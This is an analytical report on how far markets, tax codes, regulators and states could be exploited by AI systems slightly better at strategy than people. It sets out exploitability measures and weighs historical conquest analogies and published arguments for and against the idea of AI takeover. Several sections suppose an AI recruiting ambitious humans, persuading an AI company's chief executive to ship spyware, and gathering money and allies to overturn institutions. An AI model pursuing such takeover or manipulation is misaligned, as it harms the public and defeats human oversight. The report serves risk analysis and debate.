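# How exploitable human institutions are to AI systems slightly better at strategy than people

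## What it means for an institution to be exploitable

People who understand an institution's rules better than the officials who run it have often made large sums at its expense. Traders have done this to markets, accountants to tax codes and drug companies to regulators. Such cases can help us estimate how well the same institutions would resist exploitation by AI systems that are moderately better at strategy than the best human teams. People have held moderate advantages over institutions for centuries, and court files, audits and academic studies record how they used them. History offers little guidance about AI systems far beyond human understanding.

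In this report, an institution is a body or system that allocates money, rights or authority by rules, such as a stock exchange, a tax code, a licensing agency or a court. A strategic optimizer is a person, firm or AI system that searches for the actions that best serve its goal, given the rules and how others are likely to respond. The term doesn't imply bad intent. Hedge funds and corporate tax departments are strategic optimizers, and so is a parent who studies a school's admissions rules and moves house to qualify. An institution's exploitability is how much an actor who responds optimally to it can take, net of costs and penalties, before being stopped.

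### How much better than people

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of possible routes to catastrophe, distinguishes strategic competence from technical skill. Strategic competence means anticipating how other agents will respond, allocating resources, revising plans and adapting when the first move fails. The two may overlap, but a system could write excellent code and still handle a tax inspection badly.

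*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defines "strategically superhuman" agents as those better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action. Such an agent would have to outperform, for example, a bank's trading desk working with its lawyers, rather than one brilliant person. The post lists at least three skills that strategic action usually takes: predicting the world, especially other people; persuading, delegating and building coalitions; and planning and gathering resources over years while adjusting to events. In the comments, the post's author added that an agent sealed inside a simulation has no strategic power, however well it reasons, and that an agent on a laptop would qualify only if it had the resources to compete with the most capable human groups.

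A modestly superhuman AI system plans, predicts and acts in the world somewhat better than the best human teams, but they can still understand what it does. A competent auditor who saw its whole scheme could therefore follow it, so detection and correction remain possible.

One commenter objected that if people use AI tools themselves, the best human groups will improve, and AI systems might never surpass them however powerful they become. The post's author accepted this as possible in principle but did not put much hope in it, since AI systems could copy most of the improvements. For historical cases, at least, the baseline can stay fixed, because the human teams in them worked without AI. Whether officials have AI of their own affects how the institution responds, which is separate from how good its opponent is.

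### Better plans, more attempts, faster action

A system could beat a human team in different ways, and some would give it a larger advantage than others. *Superintelligence 5*, reading-group notes on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, uses the analogy of a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

People usually take better strategy to mean better plans. The system finds that two provisions, each harmless alone, are profitable together, or it predicts more accurately how an agency will react.

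Making more attempts requires no such insight. If a tax department can examine fifty provisions a year and a fleet of AI agents can examine fifty thousand, the agents may find more exploitable ones even if their judgment on each is no better than the accountants'. *Data Insights*, from the research group Epoch AI, put the growth in capacity to run AI agents at 4.6-fold in a year as of November 2026. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimated that the world's AI chips could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion tokens (fragments of words) a second in late 2025, running a model like the Chinese Kimi K2.6. Raw volume overstates the advantage, though, because copies of one model are likely to share blind spots. Attempts that involve filing a claim or placing an order also leave a trace each time, unlike reading a statute in private.

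Acting faster helps an exploiter most when the institution is slow to work out a response. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of the retailer Target, where an employee needs only seconds to stop someone from stealing chewing gum because the company worked out the procedure in advance, perhaps over months or years. If nobody had planned for a kind of theft, the response would have to wait until the company decided what to do. Models are also getting faster. O'Reilly's *This Week in AI* described a mode of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that runs at roughly 14 times the normal speed. But even a faster applicant can't collect a quarterly subsidy more than once a quarter.

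### Rules, standards and loopholes

The loopholes a strategic optimizer can find in an institution depend on how the institution defines what is allowed. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) distinguishes rules from standards purely by timing. A rule fixes in advance what the law allows, while a standard, such as "reasonable", leaves that judgment until after the act.

Speed limits are an everyday example. In the mid-1990s, Montana law required motorists to drive no faster than was "reasonable and proper" under the conditions, without giving a number. In March 1996 a patrolman ticketed Rudy Stanko for driving a nearly new Camaro at 85 miles an hour on a dry, almost empty road. The Montana Supreme Court's *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998) records that the attorney general could not tell the judges what speed would have been legal there. The answer depended on the conditions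 and, in the end, on the judgment of whichever of about 190 officers was on duty. The court struck the provision down as too vague, and by 1999 the state had a limit of 75 miles an hour on interstate highways, according to Deseret News' *Sky no longer the limit on Montanabahn*.

If a speed limit of 75 were the only rule, a driver could comply with it exactly while doing 75 in thick fog. This is a loophole, a course of action that a rule's wording permits but its purpose does not. A patch is a change to a rule meant to close a particular loophole, such as a lower limit for fog. The court noted that Montana could still punish reckless or careless driving under other statutes, which are standards. But the old standard had not kept opportunists away. The head of the state's Traffic Safety Bureau told the Deseret News that it had worked as an invitation to people who wanted to see how fast their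 cars could go.

Rules take more work to write and less to apply, so Kaplow finds that they suit conduct that recurs often. He makes an exception for fraud and tax evasion, where detailed rules can help evaders and some uncertainty may be useful. Searching for loopholes requires fixed wording, and courts have used standards to undo schemes that complied with every written rule. But Kaplow treats each precedent as partly converting a standard into a rule, so a standard that is litigated often gradually becomes open to the same search.

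A trader can profit from superior prediction, loopholes, manipulation or fraud. On a hypothetical wheat exchange, a trader who forecasts a drought better than anyone else and buys early profits from superior prediction. Other traders lose money, but no rule has failed, and the price is probably more accurate as a result. If the exchange caps the number of contracts per account but has no clause on common ownership, a trader who opens twenty accounts is legally using a loophole. A trader manipulates the price by buying heavily in the last minute of the day to push up the closing price, because a much larger contract pays out on that price. The purchases are real, but their purpose is to distort the price. Fraud requires a falsehood, such as warehouse receipts for wheat that does not exist.

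Regulatory arbitrage means arranging a transaction to get better legal treatment without changing its economic substance. The wheat trader does it by booking the same contract through a subsidiary in a country that requires a smaller deposit. Real schemes mix these categories, and lawyers can argue for years over which label fits. An AI system that used only prediction and loopholes would break no law.

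### Exploitability in games

Game theory has an exact definition of exploitability for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose player 1 commits to a strategy, σ₁. Player 2's best response is whatever strategy earns the most against it on average; call that payoff b₂(σ₁). The value of the game to player 2, v₂*, is what player 2 would earn if both sides played optimally, so that neither could gain by changing strategy alone. In the notation of *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023):

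exploitability of σ₁ = b₂(σ₁) − v₂*

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, consider a poker player who calls every bet regardless of the cards, with 200 big blinds at stake (the big blind is the larger of the two forced opening bets). The best response is to wait until all the cards are dealt, then bet everything if the chance of winning is above one half. That happens on half the hands, and the bettor wins three-quarters of those bets. The gain is ½ × (¾ − ¼) × 200, or 50 big blinds a hand. Since the players alternate positions, the value of the game is zero, so the exploitability is the full 50 big blinds a hand.

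Lisý and Bowling then tested strong poker programs. The three best programs in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition had finished almost level, with every match between them decided by less than 0.024 big blinds a hand. The researchers built a simple exploiter that had access to a program's betting probabilities, used them to infer which cards it might hold, and looked only one action ahead. They ran it against the second- and third-placed programs and some earlier entrants. All of them lost several big blinds a hand, whereas a player who folds every hand loses only 0.75. The programs' good results against one another had not revealed this weakness. The program introduced in *DeepStack* (2017) beat the same exploiter by more than 0.35 big blinds a hand, so the weakness was not inherent in the game.

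An institution with a long record against familiar opponents has roughly the same evidence behind it as the 2016 programs had. It also publishes much of its strategy in statutes and guidance. But the formal measure of exploitability captures only how large a weakness is, not how hard it is to find. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, point out that a strong chess player with one obscure losing line is as exploitable by this measure as a player who always resigns. They propose measuring how much training an opponent needs before it learns to win. For an institution, the equivalent is how much searching an opponent must do to find a weakness.

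The analogy breaks down because institutions are not fixed. They audit, sue and rewrite their rules. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that one-sided optimization among agents who adapt undermines itself, because deploying the system changes the environment it learned from. This argument does not establish how quickly that happens. If an institution takes three years to adapt, the exploiter benefits for three years. The exploiter also faces a risk, since *StratFormer* (2026) notes that a best response can become highly exploitable itself when its model of the opponent is wrong. For example, a firm that bets everything on a regulator staying passive is exposed if the regulator acts.

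### Net take

Nobody can calculate the value of the game for a tax code. A usable measure for institutions therefore counts money and time:

net take = (take per week × weeks until stopped) − (chance of penalty × penalty) − cost of finding and running the scheme

An institution's exploitability is the largest net gain that any available exploit offers the exploiter. The time it takes to stop an exploit has two parts. Detection lag is the time from the start of the exploit until someone able to act on it discovers it. Correction lag is the time from that discovery until a change stops the exploit.

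The formula comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person offends when the expected benefit exceeds what they could gain by using the same time and resources elsewhere. Under this assumption, a scheme that yields a net gain may still not be worth running if honest work pays better.

Suppose a scheme takes $1 million a week from an institution, costs $5 million to find and run, and carries a one-in-three chance of a $90 million penalty.

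| Invented case | Gross take | Expected penalty | Cost | Net take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme ends at week 50 | 50 | 30 | 5 | +15 |
| Scheme ends at week 20 | 20 | 30 | 5 | −15 |
| Week 50, weekly take 10% higher | 55 | 30 | 5 | +20 |
| Week 20, lawful loophole with no penalty | 20 | 0 | 5 | +15 |

The scheme breaks even at week 35. Increasing the weekly take by 10% raises the profit by a third, because the penalty and the cost stay the same. This is one way a modest edge can matter more than its size suggests. Stopping the scheme 10% sooner, at week 45, cuts the profit by a third. The lawful version breaks even at week 5, so an institution that relies on the threat of punishment has much less time to close a loophole than to stop a fraud.

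Each advantage of an AI system helps it exploit an institution in a different way. Better plans increase the gain or lower the chance of a penalty. Making more attempts spreads the work of searching across them and lets the system run many schemes at once. Acting faster lets it do more each week while officials keep to their usual schedules.

The formula is crude because it ignores that real schemes grow or attract imitators, and that fines often depend on how long the conduct lasted. It also treats a one-in-three chance of losing $90 million as equal to a certain loss of $30 million, although Becker reports a common view among people with judicial experience that the chance of conviction deters more than the severity of the sentence. It probably fits an actor running hundreds of small schemes, whose luck averages out, better than a person facing one prosecution. The formula also measures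 the exploiter's gain rather than the damage, which can be much larger. In the 50-week case, the institution pays out $50 million, while the exploiter's expected profit is $15 million.

### What past cases can and cannot show

The historical figures for this formula all come from schemes that somebody noticed. Schemes that nobody has noticed are missing, so the recorded detection lags are probably too short, and estimates of undetected fraud have to rest on inference. Famous cases introduce the opposite bias by making exploitation look easier than it is. Journalists and scholars write about the trade that made a billion dollars, but rarely about the attempts that an auditor ended in the first month or that never earned back the lawyers' fees. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

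Some flaws go unnoticed for a very long time. *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) uses that name for a newly discovered flaw in the law that comes to light from outside the legal system, takes effect at once without a court case, causes serious disruption and takes weeks or months to repair. Its main example is a clause of the Australian constitution, in force since 1901, that bars dual citizens from Parliament. The clause's full effect on sitting members came to light only in 2017, 116 years later. The deputy prime minister had to resign, the government's majority came under threat, and the disruption lasted about 18 months. Sadler and Sherburn reason that if specialists with little time keep stumbling on such flaws, a great many must remain. It is fair to infer that some remain, but how many is a guess. The Australian case involved disruption but no profit, so it is little evidence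 of how much someone could gain by exploiting such a flaw.

The people who exploited institutions in documented cases could read only so many statutes, needed partners who might talk, and feared prison. An AI system may be free of some of those limits, but it may also lack the bank accounts, professional licences and friends inside agencies that those people had, so their results are not a reliable minimum for what it could do. A documented case can establish that a particular method worked once, how much it took, how long it ran and what ended it. Estimating the odds that a new attempt would succeed would require a count of all attempts, including failures, and nobody kept one.

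## The view that a small strategic advantage is enough

Some people who write about AI risk think an AI system could take control of human institutions without being vastly cleverer than people. They rely mostly on historical cases in which small groups with a modest advantage beat states thousands of times their size. They most often cite the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early sixteenth century.

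### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), writing for the research group AI Impacts, used three cases to argue that someone could take over the world without first having more power than everyone else combined.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, over 200,000 of them in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés asked for an audience with the emperor, took him hostage in his own palace and governed through him. The expedition was illegal, and the Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him. Cortés surprised it, beat it and added the survivors to his army. An uprising then drove him out of the capital with heavy losses. He won after returning in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies.

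Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The empire was bigger than the Aztecs' and was going through a civil war and an epidemic. Pizarro promised that he came in peace, then ambushed the emperor's retinue at their meeting, captured the emperor and spent months giving orders through him. The Spanish did not gain complete control until 1572.

Afonso de Albuquerque had the more limited aim of seizing the strategic ports of the Indian Ocean so that Portugal could shut others out of the trade. He did this between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand soldiers. His enemies also had gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannons than he did.

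Kokotajlo doubts that technology explains all this. Steel armour, horses and good ships helped, but armoured men could still be killed and gunpowder was scarce. He doubts that 500 local warriors, given Cortés's equipment, trained to use it and then left on their own, would have conquered Mexico, even though they knew the country far better than Cortés did. He guesses, as a self-described non-expert, that they would have lacked the Spaniards' skill in strategy and diplomacy. The conquistadors knew when they could break their word and which outrages people would tolerate. He describes this advantage as "better but not that much better".

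Kokotajlo attributes this skill to experience, because it would be odd for one small region to produce so many exceptional commanders at once. The Portuguese had spent more than a century taking ports and building forts around Africa. Pizarro could copy Cortés, and Kokotajlo later read that Pizarro had interviewed him beforehand. The Incas had heard nothing of what happened to the Aztecs. They let Pizarro past their forts, came to the meeting unarmed and kept obeying their emperor after Pizarro captured him.

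That last mistake comes closest in these stories to the exploitation of an institution. The Inca state depended on the rule that people obeyed the emperor, and Pizarro found that they still followed it when the emperor was his prisoner.

The gap in experience carries over fairly well to modern institutions. A firm that has dealt with twenty tax codes knows things that the twenty-first tax agency, meeting the firm for the first time, does not. AI systems could widen this gap if every copy could use what one copy learned. Kokotajlo concedes that no AI system would have experience of conquest, but he thinks greater intelligence might substitute for it. He also expects any fighting to look more like people with AI advisers against people without them than like humans against robots, and he expects the advisers to end up in charge.

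Kokotajlo adds that if he is wrong and the conquistadors were no more cunning than their opponents, his conclusion gets stronger, because they won with even less of an advantage. But this follows only if no other factor compensated for the lack of cunning, and his critics proposed one that could have.

### Disease, allies and missing failures

Several readers, including Matthew Barnett, objected that Old World diseases accounted for much of the conquistadors' success. Smallpox swept through Mexico during Cortés's campaign, and an epidemic reached the Incas before Pizarro did. On this view, a society that loses most of its people also loses its chain of command, which leaves it far weaker than the number of survivors would suggest.

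Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Afonso's success. He also argued that even a 90% loss of strength would have left the American empires vastly stronger than a few hundred Spaniards. For a while he limited his claim to "times of chaos & disruption", but he withdrew the limit after reading three long histories of the conquests.

He had tried to avoid reading those histories as confirmation. In a follow-up post, *predictions questions about conquistadors*, he wrote down what he expected to find in a nineteenth-century history of Mexico and Peru, with probabilities, and later reported the results. He had been 80% confident he would conclude that Cortés had at least a 10% chance of winning without smallpox. He did conclude that, and thought the chance might be above 50%. Cortés had ruled Mexico for several months before smallpox arrived. The uprising against him began because his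 men massacred nobles at a festival while he was away, so it might never have happened. Smallpox also killed his allies in the city-state of Tlaxcala.

Kokotajlo tested his historical analogy more carefully than most people do, but he graded his own predictions, and one reader pointed out that the criteria were vague. Another thought the book was too old to be a good guide and recommended modern historians. The result for Peru also seems to support him less than he allows. According to the book, disease mattered there mainly because it reduced the number of troops and set off the civil war. If so, Pizarro did benefit from chaos and disruption, and the caveat that Kokotajlo withdrew still seems right for one of his three cases.

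The reader who recommended modern historians also explained the conquests differently, arguing that Cortés and Pizarro relied on local allies to bring down fairly new and very unpopular empires. The Spanish did much worse, this reader said, against the Maya, who were already fragmented. In the final assault on Tenochtitlan, Cortés's allies outnumbered his Spaniards by at least 80 to one.

Kokotajlo counts the allies as part of the evidence, because winning them over took diplomacy. That is fair as far as it goes, but this kind of diplomacy requires people who already want the institution gone, and how many there are depends on the institution rather than on the attacker's skill. Kokotajlo also wonders why no local ruler played the Spaniards off against one another. There were plenty of opportunities, since Cortés fought his own governor's troops and Pizarro fought a civil war against other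 conquistadors. His answer is that cunning was part of it, "but mostly other things". He doesn't identify those other things, which is a serious gap in an argument about how much cunning can achieve.

The same critic noted that the Portuguese achieved nothing significant in Japan and even less in China for about three hundred years, and that their hold on ports in East Africa was tenuous. Kokotajlo had argued that his list omitted few failures, because the Aztec and Inca empires were the two biggest in the Americas and there was no other region like the Indian Ocean where a similar attempt could have failed. He had also known nothing of Afonso when he began. He guessed from the first two cases that a third must exist, then looked for it and found it. The guess deserves some credit, but it doesn't establish how often such attempts succeeded.

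Kokotajlo accepted most of the critic's facts but still called the events conquests. For him, the moment that matters is when the defenders lose their last realistic chance of expelling the invader, which may come decades before the invader controls the whole country. By this reasoning, discovering an exploit would not be enough to protect an institution if the exploiter can already block a correction.

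He claims that such conquests are "occasionally possible". The three cases establish that much, and would even if a hundred other expeditions had failed.

### Other precedents

Others who hold this view have added to the list. At Hastings in 1066, a few thousand Norman and allied troops used heavy cavalry and disciplined infantry to defeat the army of a much larger kingdom, then replaced its landholders and bishops with their own people. In Petrograd in October 1917, the Bolsheviks took the telephone exchanges, bridges and railway stations before rival parties could agree on a response. In 1644 a Ming general let Manchu forces through the Great Wall to help him against rebels who had captured Beijing, and the Manchus stayed to rule China. They also cite the East India Company, a trading firm that came to govern much of India.

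In a more recent case, the directors of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. More than 90% of the staff threatened to resign, and Microsoft, a major investor, offered to hire Altman and his team. Within five days he was back as chief executive, and most of the directors who had voted against him were off the board. The board had the formal authority to dismiss him, but it could not keep him out because so many people depended on him and the company.

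People usually cite these precedents as warnings about superintelligence, which would have a far larger advantage than the Normans had. The precedents are less useful for judging a small advantage. The Bolsheviks and the Manchus moved against states that were already falling apart. Hastings is a better example, since England still had a functioning king and army. The OpenAI case is the most relevant to modern institutions because it is the only one in which written rules defined who could do what and nobody used force. But it is hard to say how much of the outcome came from superior strategy and how much from staff and investors protecting their own interests.

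### A slight edge in persuasion

Conquest takes soldiers, or at least people willing to act. The online post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* discusses how an AI system might get them. It grew out of an argument with a friend, who thought that power has something like an efficient market, in which others notice and adapt when someone finds a new way to gain power. The friend contrasted this with software, which stays vulnerable until a programmer fixes it.

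The post responds with the examples of Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte, who all gained enormous power over states that had strong reasons to resist them. It argues that an AI system could look for people with similar ambitions and help them, backing many at once and moving its support to those who made progress.

A sceptic might attribute the dictators' success to luck, since Lenin failed for years until a war gave him an opportunity. The author replies that an AI system can also fail for years and wait for a war, and that "the smarter you are the less 'luck' is needed". Lenin and Hitler had also written about their plans long before they carried them out, which suggests that they were steering towards power. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because plenty of failed revolutionaries wrote down their plans too. The author admits that most people with such ambitions fail, but relies on the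 number of attempts to make up for the low success rate.

If a recruiter makes n approaches and each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose the best human recruiter wins over 1% of the people approached, and an AI system wins over 1.2%.

| Invented case | 20 approaches | 200 approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Best human recruiter (1%) | 18% | 87% |
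| AI system (1.2%) | 21% | 91% |

Better persuasion adds three or four percentage points, while making ten times as many approaches adds about seventy. The portfolio argument therefore depends mostly on volume, which is where the friend's objection is strongest. The approaches are not really independent, because a person who refuses may report the attempt and put everyone else on guard. If the first few refusals lead to a warning, that warning may stop the AI system before it makes its two-hundredth approach.

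The author's other argument is that an AI system could gain a lot by persuading very few people, if those people have enough power. It could concentrate on the head of an AI company. The author suggests that such people got where they are partly by expecting AI to turn out well, and that they are biased, like anyone else, towards what they helped to create. Such a company supplies code that runs almost everywhere and talks to close to a billion people, so whoever persuades its chief executive could in principle ship spyware to its customers or start persuading its users. A slight edge in persuasion therefore matters far more with a chief executive than with a voter, who can offer only one vote. This assumes that a chief executive could order such things without engineers, directors or customers noticing and refusing.

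AI systems are already somewhat better than expert humans at persuading people in text on questions such as policy and charitable giving. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, reported on four experiments by researchers at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and two other universities, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems were better than the experts at changing people's views on policy and the amounts they would give to charity. The experts could match them only when the researchers placed artificial constraints on the AI systems. Getting an official to betray an employer and keep quiet about it for a year is much harder than changing someone's mind about a policy.

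In a later comment under *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, one participant doubted that superhuman persuasion will arrive soon. The participant argued that evolution has probably made humans good at persuasion, though not at mathematics, because persuading others has long affected people's chances of having children. Training an AI system to persuade may also be slow, because results take a long time to come in. The participant conceded that language models already argue well in writing. Another replied that structured argument is a different skill from that of the cult leader Charles Manson, who used drugs and power games as well as words. The experiments that Clark describes weaken the doubt about written argument but not the point about Manson.

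### The argument in premises

These writers differ in their examples, but they share an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. People built today's institutions to withstand human opponents and have tested them against nobody else.
2. People with small advantages in strategy, information or experience have sometimes overturned much larger institutions.
3. AI systems could hold such advantages, and could use them in many places at once.
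4. Therefore, modestly superhuman AI systems could overturn some of today's institutions.

Premise 1 is true, but it supports the view less than it seems to, because institutions' human opponents have included the best tax lawyers and traders. A modestly superhuman system would be only a little better than the opponents institutions have already faced. Premise 3 is plausible for written persuasion but unproven for most other kinds of strategy. It also assumes that the defenders won't have AI systems just as good. Kokotajlo answers that one system could still win in a world full of others, most of them under human control, if it were somewhat better than the rest.

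The argument depends most on premise 2, because premise 3 only multiplies the historical success rate. If a small advantage overturns a stable institution once in 20 attempts, a hundred independent attempts will almost certainly produce at least one success, but if the rate is one in 1,000, the chance is about 10%. Nobody has the count of failed attempts needed to tell which rate is closer to the truth.

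A historian could test premise 2 by listing every Spanish and Portuguese expedition against an organised state between, say, 1450 and 1600, including the failures. If expeditions with similar equipment and experience nearly always failed except where the defenders had a civil war, an epidemic or rebellious subjects, the evidence would support the premise only for institutions already in trouble. Frequent success against stable and popular states would make the premise much stronger. Modern evidence could also undermine it, if traders and tax planners who were slightly better than everyone else earned only slightly more, or lost their advantage as soon as others noticed it.

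## The view that institutions would hold

Many people who expect AI to become very capable doubt that this would give it much power over institutions. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman (2022) predicted that AI would surpass people at software engineering, hacking, marketing and some scientific work. They expected it to have a much smaller advantage in long-term strategy, because large societies are too unpredictable for elaborate plans to work.

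### Prediction and long-term plans

Barak and Edelman compare strategy to weather forecasting. Detailed numerical models beat simple rules by a wide margin a few days ahead, but the margin shrinks for longer forecasts until the best model does no better than a rule of thumb. Beyond that point, extra skill, data and computing power add almost nothing. Barak and Edelman think the same is true of predicting companies and countries, because they contain many people who are hard to predict and who react to one another.

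They therefore distinguish short-term goals from long-term ones. Designing a bridge, winning a chess game and choosing shares to hold for a week are short-term goals, because someone can judge the result on its own merits. A company's strategy for the next decade is a long-term goal, and nobody can assess it confidently until the company has carried it out.

Long-term goals are also harder to train for. Suppose an AI system learns by trial and error, gets a reward only at the end of a task, and has a 5% risk of reaching a dead end at each step. It will finish about 60% of ten-step tasks but fewer than 1% of hundred-step tasks, so on the longer tasks it will rarely get a reward to learn from. A chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move, which nobody can do with a merger or an election.

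Barak and Edelman also think that an AI system pursuing long-term goals should be compared with people who have short-term AI tools, not people alone, because people will have such tools. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive whose engineers and advisers are AI systems, the other run entirely by AI. The first firm's advisers have to explain how each recommendation would improve something measurable, such as market share. An AI chief executive might have a better strategy that nobody could summarise, but the board would have to trust it blindly, and Barak and Edelman doubt that a sensible board would.

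Kokotajlo expected human leaders' AI advisers to end up in charge. Barak and Edelman are more hopeful because checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. For example, undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics, although discovering it took several scientific revolutions. Their argument applies better to a proof or a bridge than to advice about a rival's intentions, which an executive may have no way to check.

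It is uncertain how much prediction can still improve. Daniel Reeves and colleagues found in 2010 that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports results and 6% on box-office takings. The blogger Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026) that sports leagues deliberately keep results uncertain, with salary caps and drafts, and that world events are easier to predict. Using past improvements in forecasting and chess, he roughly estimates that if a market gave a 50% chance to an event that later happened, the best possible AI forecaster would on average have given it between 54% and 62%. That edge would be valuable to a trader who makes thousands of bets, but it would do little to ensure that a single ten-year plan succeeds.

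A good strategist may not need a ten-year forecast, though. Pizarro could not have predicted the Inca civil war years ahead, but he took advantage of it when he arrived. An AI system could gather money and allies, wait, and revise its plan every week using only week-ahead predictions. Barak and Edelman's argument is strong against plans that depend on a long chain of moves and countermoves, but much weaker against opportunism. One reader of the essay added that an AI system needs only one long-term strategy that works, whereas Barak and Edelman would have to rule out all of them.

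Much of the exploitation institutions face is also short-term as Barak and Edelman define it. A tax lawyer can check on paper whether two provisions combine into a loophole, and a trader knows within days whether a trade made money. Barak and Edelman expect AI to do best at tasks like these. They would rely on defenders having the same tools, for example to write more software with a mathematical proof of security. A tax code is harder to secure this way because nobody has stated its purpose precisely enough for a program to check the law against it.

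### Swedish leaders' test scores

Barak and Edelman support their argument with Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance examinations, which they took from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues. The table gives the average score for each occupation in standard deviations above the mean. In a normal, bell-shaped distribution, about 16% of people score more than one standard deviation above the mean.

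| Occupation | Cognitive score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | +1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | +1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | +0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | +0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | +0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | +0.6 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | +0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | +0.4 | 675 |

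Chief executives of large companies earned three times as much as doctors but scored lower. Barak and Edelman reason that if quick information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above the mean. They accept that companies might do better with cleverer executives, but find it implausible that companies would pay executives so much and overlook this possibility.

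No occupation could have passed the three-standard-deviation test. The army's scale runs from 1 to 9, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, so even a perfect score is only two standard deviations above the mean.

The scores also rise with the size of the company, from +0.4 to +0.85, and pay nearly triples. This is consistent with larger organisations taking more ability to run, although clever people might also win promotion for other reasons. Doctors probably score highest because medical schools select for academic ability, while boards look for other qualities as well. Average scores show who gets a job, but measuring how much ability helps in the job would require comparing the results of executives who differed in test scores but were otherwise similar.

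Another reader of the essay questioned the division of jobs into short-term and long-term. Scientists may follow a research programme for decades, while many executives worry about the next quarter and many politicians about the next election. If so, the table does not compare short horizons with long ones.

The data do support the narrower claim that leading a company or a country takes a good deal that an army test does not measure. An AI system that was better only at what such tests measure might therefore be an ordinary chief executive.

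### Power instead of intelligence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people in the debate pay too much attention to intelligence. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that what matters is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have almost the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because of better knowledge and tools. They see AI as another such tool, and see no useful sense in which an AI system is more intelligent than people working with AI.

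People who hold this view expect AI systems to keep gaining capabilities, perhaps indefinitely. But they think a capable system becomes dangerous only if it also acquires power, and that people can prevent this. They recommend audits, live monitoring, automatic shut-offs and giving each system access only to what its task requires. An organisation can apply these controls to the AI systems it runs itself, but a tax agency can't apply them to a taxpayer's AI system, and sees only the return that the system files.

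Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that chess is a misleading example, because speed of calculation is decisive in chess but irrelevant in most work. In his slides for a talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguished limits on speed of calculation from intrinsic limits, as in writing, and from limits of knowledge, as in medical research, where nobody yet has the facts. They think that where a faster mind would not help, trained people already perform close to the best possible level, and that the remaining mistakes are "irreducible error", which comes from chance in the events.

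In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They acknowledged that "meaningfully" is open to some interpretation, because people have small, well-known weaknesses, such as poor calibration in forecasting and limited patience in persuasion.

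The prediction about forecasting looks doubtful. Astral Codex Ten reported in August 2026 that AI forecasters have come close to the accuracy of the best humans and are still improving. A 2026 critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, treats the predictions about both forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be false.

That seems premature for persuasion, because the prediction covers only acts against a person's own interest. The experiments in which AI systems beat expert persuaders measured views on policy, which people can change without losing anything, and donations to charity, which people often make willingly. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this objection to an earlier study, in which an AI system tried to talk people into giving up a £20 bonus.

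Even if they are right about persuasion, that may do little to protect an institution. Someone who wants a favour from an official can often give the official a reason to grant it, such as a job offer, a campaign donation or less paperwork. An AI system with money could do the same.

### The reply from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, the research group where Kokotajlo now works, answered in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It accepted that some error is irreducible but saw no reason for the limit to be at the human level. In 1980, professional pundits would have seemed to mark the limit of forecasting. By 2010 the best individual forecasters had passed them, and by 2020 teams of those forecasters were better still. The group compared assuming that the current leader has reached the maximum to timing the fastest human runner at 25 miles an hour and concluding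 that this is also the speed of light. In a footnote, it conceded that the limits of forecasting are so poorly understood that they could be exactly at the current human level.

A reader who broadly agreed with the group objected that running records improve by smaller and smaller amounts. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept such small improvements and deny only that they will lead to runaway growth. This is a fair defence of their wider view, but it doesn't show that institutions would hold against a modestly superhuman AI system, which needs to be only slightly better than the best human teams.

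Narayanan and Kapoor expected cautious organisations to adopt AI slowly in high-stakes work. The AI Futures Project replied that the most aggressive users will set the pace of adoption, and cited a survey in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, largely without their hospitals' involvement. Uneven adoption affects how well people with AI tools can compete against AI systems, because attackers and defenders may get their tools at different times. If a hedge fund adopts a new model in a week and its regulator needs two years to buy it, the regulator's staff will have to compete without it for those two years.

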